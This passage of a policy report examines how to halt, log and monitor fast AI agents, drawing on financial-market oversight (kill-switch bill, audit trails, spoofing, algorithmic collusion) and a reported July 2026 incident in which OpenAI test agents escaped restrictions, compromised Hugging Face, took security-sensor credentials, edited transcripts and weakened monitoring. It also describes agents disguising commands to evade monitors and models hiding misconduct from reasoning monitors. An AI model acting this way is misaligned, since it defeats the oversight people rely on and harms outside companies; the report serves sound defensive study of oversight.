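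The government's part of this would be slow. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Before issuing an order, the department would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. By comparison, the attack on Hugging Face went from internet access to compromise in about 77 hours. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government would be "very unlikely" to use such a law fast enough. He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum.

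Thierer's first objection is convincing for the emergency orders but not for the duty to keep a working off switch, because a company could use its own switch without waiting for anyone. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping runs on 19 July, and a month later it was still developing tools to find and halt all the tests of a given type. A legal duty could have made it build those tools sooner. However, the bill sets no maximum shutdown time, and a switch that takes a day to work would be little use against a fast agent.

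The bill might not have covered that incident anyway. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, but most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. It also excludes incidents during "structured testing". A court might decide that this exclusion ends once agents leave the test and attack another company, but the bill's text is unclear on this point.

A false alarm that shuts down a widely used model could do much more damage than one that pauses a test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that customers temporarily lost access to new Anthropic models in June 2026 because of US export controls. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* advises companies to make sure they can switch to another supplier's model if theirs goes offline. That is sensible for ordinary work, but if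 the software switches automatically, a dangerous task could continue on the replacement model despite the halt.

To limit such damage, the bill directs the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version. A mistaken order would then do less damage, which would make it easier for the department to issue orders early.

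### Stopping agents spread over many systems

Switching off a model does not remove everything its agents have set up. On 9 July alone, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens that would work for a year, ran code in another company's workload on the cloud provider Modal and used leaked credentials to store data in an outside account. If OpenAI had stopped every run that evening, the tokens would still have worked and the data would still have been in the outside account. A complete halt also requires cancelling credentials and warning the other companies.

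Stopping the model still matters most, because agents can't choose their next action without it. The closest thing to a test of this was the sudden, unexplained stop of many agents on 12 July, after which activity against Hugging Face fell steeply. Agents running on a model that anyone can download would be much harder to stop, since no single company controls all the copies.

The agents also must not have access to the switch. On 19 July they obtained credentials for OpenAI's security sensors, and an agent with similar access to the halting system might be able to disable it. OpenAI is now adding network controls that its test systems should not be able to change, even if agents take over one of the machines.

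Companies can find out how well a halt works by practising it. An overseer could pick a harmless run at random, order staff to stop it, and measure the time until the last process ends and the last credential stops working. If that takes three hours, the overseer should plan checks around a three-hour response, even if the written rule allows 30 minutes.

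## Keeping records that reveal coordination

An automatic halt needs a trigger, but when several traders or AI agents act together, each may do nothing that looks wrong. The misconduct appears only when someone compares their actions. An overseer can do this afterwards if the records allow it, and some coordination is slow enough that the overseer can still intervene in time.

### Two records that each look fine

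Suppose the manufacturer assigns its purchasing to two AI agents. One adds new suppliers to the system, and the other pays invoices from suppliers in it. If the first adds a fictitious supplier and the second pays it $2,000, a reviewer who reads only the new entry sees an ordinary company with a bank account, and one who reads only the payment sees a modest sum going to an approved supplier. Only someone with both records can notice that the payment followed the entry by a few seconds.

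Random sampling is bad at detecting this. A 5% sample has a 5% chance of including any given record, but only a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) of including both records in a pair. If the agents invent 20 suppliers and pay each of them once, the chance that the sample contains at least one complete pair is about 5%. If a scheme needs three records from three agents, the chance of drawing all three is one in 8,000.

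The remedy is easy if every record carries a common label, such as a supplier number. A reviewer who draws either record in a pair can then look up the other, which raises the chance of seeing both records in at least one of the 20 pairs from 5% to 87%, although the reviewer still has to recognise the fraud.

### Orders that never became trades

Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they trade. A large offer to sell suggests that the price is about to fall, so other traders lower their prices and the spoofer buys cheaply. Fast traders cancel most of their orders for honest reasons, so a single cancelled order doesn't prove spoofing. The evidence is a pattern in which one person repeatedly moves big orders on one side of the market before they can trade, while making small real trades on the other side.

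Navinder Sarao spoofed the market in E-mini futures for years, including on the day of the Flash Crash. In its 2015 complaint, the CFTC alleged that at times that day his orders made up at least a fifth of all sell orders in the market, and that his program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. The exchange had already questioned him about his orders, but police did not arrest him until April 2015. He pleaded guilty the next year, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

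Anyone who looked only at completed trades would have missed the scheme. US regulators' older system for requesting share-trading data from brokers covers only completed trades and omits changed or cancelled orders, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). An AI agent's log has the same gap if it records only the actions that succeeded. An overseer may learn more from fifty refused requests for a password than from the one that was granted.

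### Jane Street's shares and options

The Indian case against Jane Street, a US trading firm, is harder because it involves several markets at once. In an interim order on 3 July 2025, SEBI, India's securities regulator, accused the firm of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. It alleged that Jane Street's companies traded shares and futures to hold the index up while they built large positions in options that would gain if it fell. The order concerns 21 days on which options expired, the first in early 2023, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026).

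Between January 2023 and March 2025 the group earned 444 billion rupees on index options and lost 77 billion on shares and futures. SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48 billion rupees, or about $570 million. An overseer who saw only the share and futures trades would have seen a firm losing money and had little reason to suspect cheating.

Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* that Jane Street denies manipulating the market and says it was doing conventional index arbitrage. An arbitrageur compares the shares in an index with the derivatives based on it, buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other, and so also holds opposite positions in two markets. Linked records can therefore show that two trades belong together, but not why someone made them.

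SEBI issued its order about two and a half years after the first trades, despite earlier checks. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* describes two reviews, one by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's own surveillance department a month later. Both reportedly found no proof of manipulation and recommended no further action. The exchange sent Jane Street a caution notice in February 2025. According to Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT*, the firm stopped trading for a few weeks but resumed because, its lawyer said, SEBI never explained what counted as a "large" position.

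SEBI barred Jane Street from trading in July 2025 and lifted the ban about two weeks later, after the firm deposited the disputed sum. The appeal is now largely about records. Jane Street wants SEBI's order logs, with the time, price, quantity and counterparty of each trade. SEBI says it has handed over more than ten gigabytes of data and that the counterparties are irrelevant because it does not accuse them of colluding. Tiwari (2026), in *Jane Street appeal*, reports that on 21 October 2026 the appeal tribunal reserved its decision on the request. SEBI said the matter was still at the investigative stage, so nobody had yet ruled on whether the firm manipulated the market.

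Anyone accused of coordination is likely to ask for the same kind of data, so the overseer should keep it in a form they can examine. The overseer's own notes also need trustworthy dates. Jane Street's lawyer argued that the file data dated part of SEBI's analysis to 23 July 2025, almost three weeks after the order.

A pattern may be easier to look for after it has been found once. In September 2026, SEBI accused two related entities of using alternating futures trades to distort the prices of smaller shares and profit on options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

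### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) after the Flash Crash. According to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, it remains the only comprehensive source of data on US market events. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and the exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

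Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares, and the broker sends half the order to each of two exchanges. One half trades and the broker cancels the other. Each firm reports its own part under its own order number, and the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) links the numbers into a single chain from the customer's request to the trade and the cancellation. It also gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trading across several brokers. Since January 2026 the CAT no longer has to hold names or addresses, so regulators who find suspicious trading under a code have to ask the broker whose it is.

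The data arrive in stages.

| Deadline (New York time) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., one day after the trade | Exchanges and brokers report their data |
| Noon the same day | The operator tells them about errors |
| 8 a.m., two days after the trade | Regulators can see the raw data |
| 8 a.m., three days after | Firms send in their corrections |
| 8 a.m., six days after | Regulators can see corrected and linked data |

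This timetable is far too slow to stop a spoofer the same afternoon, though it is quick enough to deter spoofing or explain it afterwards. If OpenAI had kept its agents' records on the same timetable in July 2026, overseers would have had the raw data for 8 July on the morning of 10 July, almost a day before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The linked data would have arrived on 14 July at the earliest, after the attack was over. For fast agents, an overseer needs at least a rough version of the links within hours and can correct them later.

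The SEC expected the CAT to cost about $56 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and savings have brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. Volume explains much of the overrun, since the plan allowed for roughly 15 trillion records a year and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Even at the first 2025 budget, collecting and linking that many events would cost less than $2 per million.

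The CAT covers shares and options on exchanges but not futures. The E-minis that Sarao traded are futures, so the CAT, though inspired by the Flash Crash, would not contain the orders he placed that day. A regulator who suspected someone of using futures to move share prices would have to combine the CAT with other records. Records of AI agents can have a similar gap if they include every command but not the messages that agents leave for one another in shared files.

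In March, the SEC (2026) allowed the exchanges to save money by deleting all CAT data more than three years old. Police took longer than that to arrest Sarao, and the earliest trades in the Jane Street case are now nearly four years old. Investigators can copy what they need once they have opened a case, but by then the early evidence may have been deleted. A company should keep its agents' records for longer than its slowest investigation is likely to take, perhaps moving older ones to cheaper storage.

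Who should run the CAT and who should pay for it are in dispute. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the scheme for sharing its costs but left the system running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and fund it with money appropriated by Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as now. Anyone, including the 29 exchanges and associations that currently run the CAT, can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

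### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Investigators can look for a spoofer's plan. But pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement, as Chesterman pointed out, and they can learn to do so by themselves.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two programs repeatedly set prices. The programs started with no knowledge of the market. They tried prices at random and gradually favoured those that had earned the most, given what both had charged in the previous round. They usually settled on prices well above the competitive level and earned most of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made.

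To find out what kept prices up, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival then cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. The temporary price war made the cut unprofitable, much as it would in a human cartel. An overseer could not have learned this from ordinary price records, because there was no price war while both programs kept prices high.

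The programs needed an average of about 850,000 rounds of learning before their behavior stabilized. That takes ten days if they set a price every second, but 97 years if they set one every hour. A company could shorten this time by training its program in a simulation first, and an overseer who watched only the real market would then see none of the learning.

Evidence from real shops also points to a slow process. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, margins rose about a year after both adopted the software, but did not rise if only one did. This would fit programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other, although the data cannot show what the programs had learned.

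A periodic audit can catch a harm that takes a year to appear. A competition authority that compared margins every six months could notice the rise soon after it began. The German study was possible because the country has required petrol stations since 2013 to report every price change to a central database. But the database did not record which stations used pricing software, so Assad and colleagues had to infer it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices more often or respond faster to a rival. Recording which program set each price would have made this inference unnecessary.

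Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found something similar among simulated AI traders, which learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. In some markets, this happened because the traders punished aggressive trading, much like Calvano's programs. In others, it happened because they learned badly. A trader that lost money on an aggressive strategy through bad luck never used it again, and since all the traders learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

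The second route is harder for an overseer to detect. If the traders aren't punishing each other, a forced price cut provokes no retaliation, so the test that exposed Calvano's programs would probably find nothing. The overseer would have to compare the traders' profits with an estimate of what they would earn under competition, and such estimates are open to dispute.

Some AI systems may need less than a year to reach prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pricing agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, did so in experiments that lasted only 300 rounds. At one price an hour, 300 rounds take less than two weeks. Such models are trained on a great deal of text about business, so they do not have to learn by trial and error that price wars are costly. Small changes in the wording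 of the instructions also affected how high prices went, even though none of the instructions mentioned collusion.

An authority could keep its six-monthly review for older pricing software but would need to check language-model agents every few days. It could also ask companies to test their pricing agents against copies of one another before using them, and again whenever the model or its instructions change. This testing requires an audit trail that includes the instructions.

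### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

Keeping records takes less work than reading them. In METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, working from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word). Even if each were only a million tokens long, a person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read them all.

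The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading and used about $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. METR took no payment but accepted the credits for free. Few companies would spend that much on every test, so probably no person or AI will read most transcripts unless something draws attention to them.

METR calls its AI assistants "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight what mattered most. They also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

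The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the assistants' work but could not rule them out. Using a model from another company would reduce that worry, though it might well make the same kinds of mistake. METR believes a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

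An auditor who accepts records selected for known signs of trouble is unlikely to find other kinds of trouble. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of that selection, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, using a simpler rule that picked out agents that had used the main message board. The investigators expanded and revised their report considerably as a result.

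To check that the new set was reasonably complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good test for any audit trail, but it requires two separate records of the same event.

METR checked its estimates of when individual actions happened against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Such estimates can show which day an agent joined the attack, but may not show which of two agents proposed a step and which followed if the interaction took less than a minute. Financial regulators have long required brokers to synchronise their clocks for this reason, and the SEC's new proposal would extend some of those requirements to exchanges, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

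### Records that agents cannot change

METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every case it found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI found that its graders' and monitors' logs were unaffected. The two findings may be consistent if they concern different logs, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they do.

An audit trail has to come from a system that the agents cannot access, as does the evidence given to a reviewing model. An overseer can also compare an agent's transcript with records from the network, the bank or the other company involved. If the transcript lists one payment and the bank's records list two, the overseer knows something is wrong, even without knowing how it happened.

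The overseer also needs to copy the records as they arise. The copy of the message board that METR studied dates from 20 July. By 19 July agents had administrator rights over the system that held the board, so METR could not rule out that they had deleted or edited messages, though it thought this unlikely. Copying the board every minute to storage that accepts new entries but no changes would have shown whether they had. Numbering the entries sequentially also helps, because a missing number reveals a deletion.

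Even a complete log doesn't let investigators rerun the model. METR could not question the research model that most of the agents ran on, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same again. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and search their training data, and it expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company that wants to allow this has to keep a secure, working copy of the exact model for as long as it keeps the logs.

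## Running AI monitors and auditing them periodically

METR's investigators could get through about 1,300 transcripts only because AI models did most of the reading. A company that wants to catch misconduct while its agents are still working has more transcripts every day than people can read, so it needs an AI monitor. People then have to check the monitor, which they can do only slowly.

### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

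In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the agents that its own staff use to write software. A strong model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed 99.9% of the agents' traffic. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning, and the more severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The unreviewed 0.1% came mostly from unusual setups.

The monitor caught agents that had disguised commands to get past it or had tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had seen no sabotage or scheming by then, and thought the agents were mostly too eager to finish their tasks. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported independently. That is a fairly weak test, because employees report only what they notice, and an agent trying to fool the monitor might fool them too.

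The 99.9% figure applied only to coding agents. OpenAI had concentrated on those and paid less attention to research workloads, which included the tests behind the July 2026 incident. Even for coding agents, coverage was probably lower than 99.9%. METR and Redwood Research tested the version of the monitoring that OpenAI used until 21 July and found that about 10% of the coding traffic it should have covered between May and July might have gone unreviewed. Overseers should ask what a coverage figure is a percentage of, and compare it with an independent count of the runs.

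OpenAI has since extended the system to all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the four stages of monitoring. The first stage uses little computing power, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

| Stage | What it examines | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns inside the model while it runs | Anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest |
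| AI reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Anything that still looks suspicious |
| Investigating agent | The agent's earlier transcripts, and evidence from code that the investigator runs | Possible security problems |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs and other records from outside the conversation | Cases that a person should see |

Internal coding traffic and the training of the most advanced models go straight to the AI reviewer, without passing through the probes. The reviewer runs at the end of each agent turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes, which matters because an agent can work for hours in a single turn.

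Even with checks that often and alerts that reach staff within 15 minutes, an agent could act for about 75 minutes before staff must pause it under the 30-minute response rule.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Monitoring a model during training carries another risk. If the model earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to keep misbehaving without revealing it in its reasoning. OpenAI has observed this, so it leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. But a run that succeeded by cheating can still teach the model to cheat, unless another part of the training discourages it.

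### A thousand alerts a day

Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff receive nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, reading them takes 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

| Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Reading time a day |
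|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 168 hours |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | About 1,000 | 168 hours |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | About 100 | 18 hours |
| 90% | 1% | 9 | About 10,000 | 1,668 hours |

Because there are 100,000 harmless sessions for every harmful one, the workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Making the monitor less sensitive is therefore tempting. If lowering false alarms to 0.01% also lowered the share of harmful sessions caught to 60%, two or three people could read every alert, but the monitor would miss four harmful sessions a day instead of one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed session does.

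Adding a second reviewer usually works better. Suppose another model examines the 1,009 alerts and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. People then get about 58 alerts, eight of them real, and can read them all in under ten hours, but the system misses roughly one more session a day. The later stages of OpenAI's monitoring filter alerts in this way, but OpenAI did not publish their detection rates when it described them, so outsiders can't work out how many harmful runs get through.

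In the original example, a person who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which reviewers collect cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. How they interpret the cues depends partly on their experience and on how serious they think a mistake would be. Reviewers who are used to false alerts may therefore wait for much stronger evidence than the company would want.

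The company could measure this by mixing 20 known harmful sessions into each day's alerts and counting how many the reviewers dismiss. The extra sessions would add a little over three hours of reading a day.

Reviewers can also notice the right information and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, as OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have done with the alert of 27 June.

### Which alerts people read first

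Companies also sort alerts by severity. Suppose a program marks 100 of the 1,009 alerts as urgent, including seven of the nine real ones. Staff can read the urgent alerts in about 17 hours, instead of 168 for all of them. But the other two real alerts each day go into the queue with about 900 false ones, and perhaps nobody ever reads them.

OpenAI also prioritizes which alerts get its staff's attention. In October it acknowledged that false alarms prevented it from paging staff around the clock about everything. It paged them at night only about the training of its most advanced models. It limited paging for other traffic to working hours and switched it off for internal coding traffic. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday might then wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. In July, OpenAI's agents needed 77 hours to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers.

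The severity rating can also be wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports two cases in which agents weakened monitoring. Neither case received OpenAI's top severity rating or led to an automatic stop.

The company should probably treat any interference with monitoring as severe, whatever the agent's reason. A low rating is understandable because switching off an alert does no damage by itself, but the company may then learn nothing about the damage that follows. In August OpenAI was drawing up severity rules for attempts to get round safeguards and for unauthorised coordination between agents.

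An overseer can check the sorting by having someone read a random 5% of the alerts that the program did not mark as urgent. In the example, that would take about seven and a half hours a day and turn up one real alert that the program had misfiled about every ten days. This would show that the sorting program needs work, though it would not catch the misconduct in time. The program should also count alerts by run, since five minor alerts about one agent may deserve more attention than a single alert that looks serious.

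### What a slow audit of the monitor can find

Auditors can't read a million sessions a day, but they can estimate how many harmful ones the monitor misses.

One way to audit a monitor is to check a random sample of the sessions it did not flag. The monitor in the example misses one harmful session a day, so a 5% sample would include a missed session about once every 20 days. The sample would be about 50,000 sessions a day, so another AI model would have to do most of the reading. Over three months, the audit would find four or five misses at best. That would prove that the monitor misses some harmful sessions, but would hardly be enough to tell a monitor that catches 90% of them from one that catches 80%.

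Auditors can get an answer much faster, within a day, by planting test cases. If they plant 200 harmful sessions and the monitor catches 180, its true detection rate for similar sessions is probably between 85% and 93%. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of misconduct the auditors haven't thought of, because they can't plant those.

RTS 6, the EU rule on algorithmic trading, already requires trading firms to assess their own trading programs and the controls on them every year. The risk management department writes a report, the internal auditors (if the firm has any) examine it and senior management approves it. The assessment includes a test of whether the firm's systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. A company with AI agents could use a similar test to see how its alerts, and the people who read them, would cope on a day with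 twice the usual traffic.

The US rule for brokers, Rule 15c3-5, also requires a yearly review, and the chief executive has to certify each year that the controls comply. This gives the chief executive a strong reason to ask whether the controls work, though it doesn't guarantee that they do.

The two trading accidents show that a yearly review can catch long-lasting faults but is likely to miss those that cause harm within days. Citigroup left a price control at an emergency setting for more than two years, which a competent yearly review should have caught. Knight Capital introduced the fault into its software a few days before its accident, so a yearly review would almost certainly have missed it.

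PCAOB inspections are a closer precedent for auditing a monitor, because the inspectors check people whose job is to check others. In 2024 they found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023, even though the auditors knew they might be inspected. The share among all audits is probably lower, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones, and a deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

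The inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries kept PCAOB inspectors out, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), he found that auditors open to inspection reported more material weaknesses and more often doubted that a client would survive. He saw no such difference between the two groups before the inspections began, which makes it less likely that other differences between the countries explain the result.

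AI developers have no equivalent of the PCAOB. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its voluntary pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The assessment covered four weeks and ended on 16 March, eight weeks before OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another.

### Models that change between reviews

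A yearly audit is useful if the thing it examines stays much the same for most of the year, as an accounting department usually does. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 in March 2026 to GPT-6.2 in November, so a review in March would have provided no direct evidence about any GPT-6 model. If a company replaces its model every two months, the results of a yearly review apply to its current model for at most two months of the year.

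The newer rules for AI developers combine reviews on fixed dates with reviews after a change. SB 53 is a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models. Companies can sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | At fixed intervals | After a change or an incident |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, for trading firms | Self-assessment every year | Tests before a substantial update to a trading system |
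| SB 53, for large AI developers | Review of the safety framework every year; summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Report with each new or substantially modified model; report of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | Assessment of the safety framework every year; updated report on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions | Report on each new model; update if the case for accepting its risks no longer holds; report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

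None of these intervals is short enough to stop an attack that takes 77 hours, but some could catch the build-up to one. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face 60 days after that first message of 12 May. A quarterly summary of internal risks would have had about a two-in-three chance of falling due between those dates, but it could have included only what the company had understood by then.

Reviews triggered by a change avoid some of the wait for a scheduled audit. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy required a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable than the last one assessed, roughly equivalent to a fourfold increase in computing power, or when six months of improvements had accumulated since that assessment. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers. It has also undertaken to report, in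 the documentation for new frontier reasoning models, how easily a monitor can detect misconduct from their reasoning, so its monitors are also checked when such models are released.

A model's capabilities can also trigger more oversight. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" level in an area such as cybersecurity must have adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level brings further requirements. Help Net Security reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided its Astra model might have reached the Critical level, and that it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

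These triggers work only if somebody notices the change. A new model is easy to notice, but behaviour can also change within a single training run, as unauthorised communication between OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which staff saw a long-running model fail in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added new tests and monitoring before it restored limited use. An unexpected failure is therefore a good reason for a review, even when the developer has changed nothing on purpose.

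A company should also rerun its test cases whenever it changes the model its monitor is built on. According to OpenAI, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two of its sister models, partly because staff had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. A company that switched to another model to save money could therefore catch fewer cases, even if it kept the same instructions.

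### The dispute over automated oversight

Many people in the industry think that only automated oversight can keep up with automated action. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Simple arithmetic supports this view. To spend ten minutes on each of a million sessions in one working day, the company would need more than 20,000 full-time reviewers, and they would still finish long after a fast harm was over.

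Critics answer that a monitor is another unverified system. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that a monitor can check only what the watched system exposes, and can become outdated when that system changes. It gives the example of a monitor that covers 99% of the ways an agent can affect the world. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. If each of 500 actions had an independent 1% chance of falling outside the monitor's coverage, the chance that at least one would do so is more than 99%.

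That calculation is a weaker argument than it appears, because most of the unseen actions would be harmless and an attack that needs many steps would give the monitor many chances to see one of them. The argument is strong for harm that takes a single action, and for an agent that looks for the uncovered 1% and stays there.

*The Two Boundaries* also objects that a monitor only observes, and that once it can block an action it is no longer a monitor. This objection is mostly about definitions. A monitor that can trigger an automatic halt prevents some harm, though not the harm done before the halt.

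Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes a different objection in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He welcomes monitoring as an extra layer of defence and praised OpenAI for pausing a misbehaving model. But he does not think catching models each time is a medium- or long-term solution if a company knows they will try to escape their restrictions whenever this helps them finish a task, because they will get better at escaping. In his view, using the incidents to find the underlying problem can work, but a company that just patches each one as it appears is "sitting on a time bomb".

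It is harder for supporters of automated oversight to explain why there are a million sessions to watch. With the same error rates and 10,000 sessions a day, the monitor would produce about ten false alarms, which one person could read in under two hours. A company that says people can't keep up with its agents has usually also decided how many agents to run and how much access to give them, and it could decide differently. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The pauses were costly, but they show that companies can partly choose how fast they move.

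Running fewer agents does not make each one slower, however. A single agent with a password it shouldn't have can do damage in minutes, and a person who reads ten alerts a day will not stop it in time. So a fast system, once deployed, needs a fast monitor or a check before it acts, as supporters argue, though the critics are right that having a monitor should not decide whether a company deploys the system. A company that relies on a monitor should at least record how many agents it thinks people could oversee without one, so that an auditor can see how much the company depends on the monitor.

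### What stays fixed long enough to audit

One compromise is to let machines do the fast work and have people audit what stays the same between audits, such as spending limits, halt rules and test cases. This approach works well for some of these and badly for others.

Spending limits are the easiest to audit. A limit of $10,000 a day on payments to new suppliers means the same thing after the company replaces its model. An auditor can read the setting, try to send a payment that exceeds it and check who has changed it during the year. But agents may later find a way round the limit, such as paying through an account it doesn't cover. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models continually test its barriers, rather than waiting for an auditor to do so, by trying to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. A human auditor could then examine a year of those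 attempts and check how long each gap stayed open.

Halt rules are, in principle, nearly as easy to audit. An auditor can read the rule that staff must pause a run after a serious alert, then check the alert records for cases in which they did not. It is harder to audit what counts as a serious alert, because that depends on how the monitor rates alerts and may shift whenever the model behind it changes, even if the written rule stays the same.

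A slow audit can run the same test cases every year to check whether a model or a monitor has got worse, but fixed cases lose value as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Contrary to what one might expect, OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained somewhat useful for ranking models, but they were a poorer guide to how often a model would misbehave.

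OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to invent new situations and adapt them to the model's answers. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without admitting it. OpenAI then turns such discoveries into fixed tests. This improves coverage, but the set of tests keeps growing, so last year's score is not comparable with this year's. An overseer probably needs a small set of cases that never changes, for comparison over time, and a larger set that changes constantly and that the agents have never seen. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a useful safeguard from OpenAI's September guidelines, under which developers should track how often models recognise that they are in a test and set a level at which this blocks further progress.

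### When the monitor and the agent miss the same things

The compromise is weakest where the monitor and the agent have the same blind spots. If neither detects that an action is dangerous, the monitor raises no alert to trigger the halt rule. The people who wrote the test cases may have missed the danger too, especially if they used a similar model to write them.

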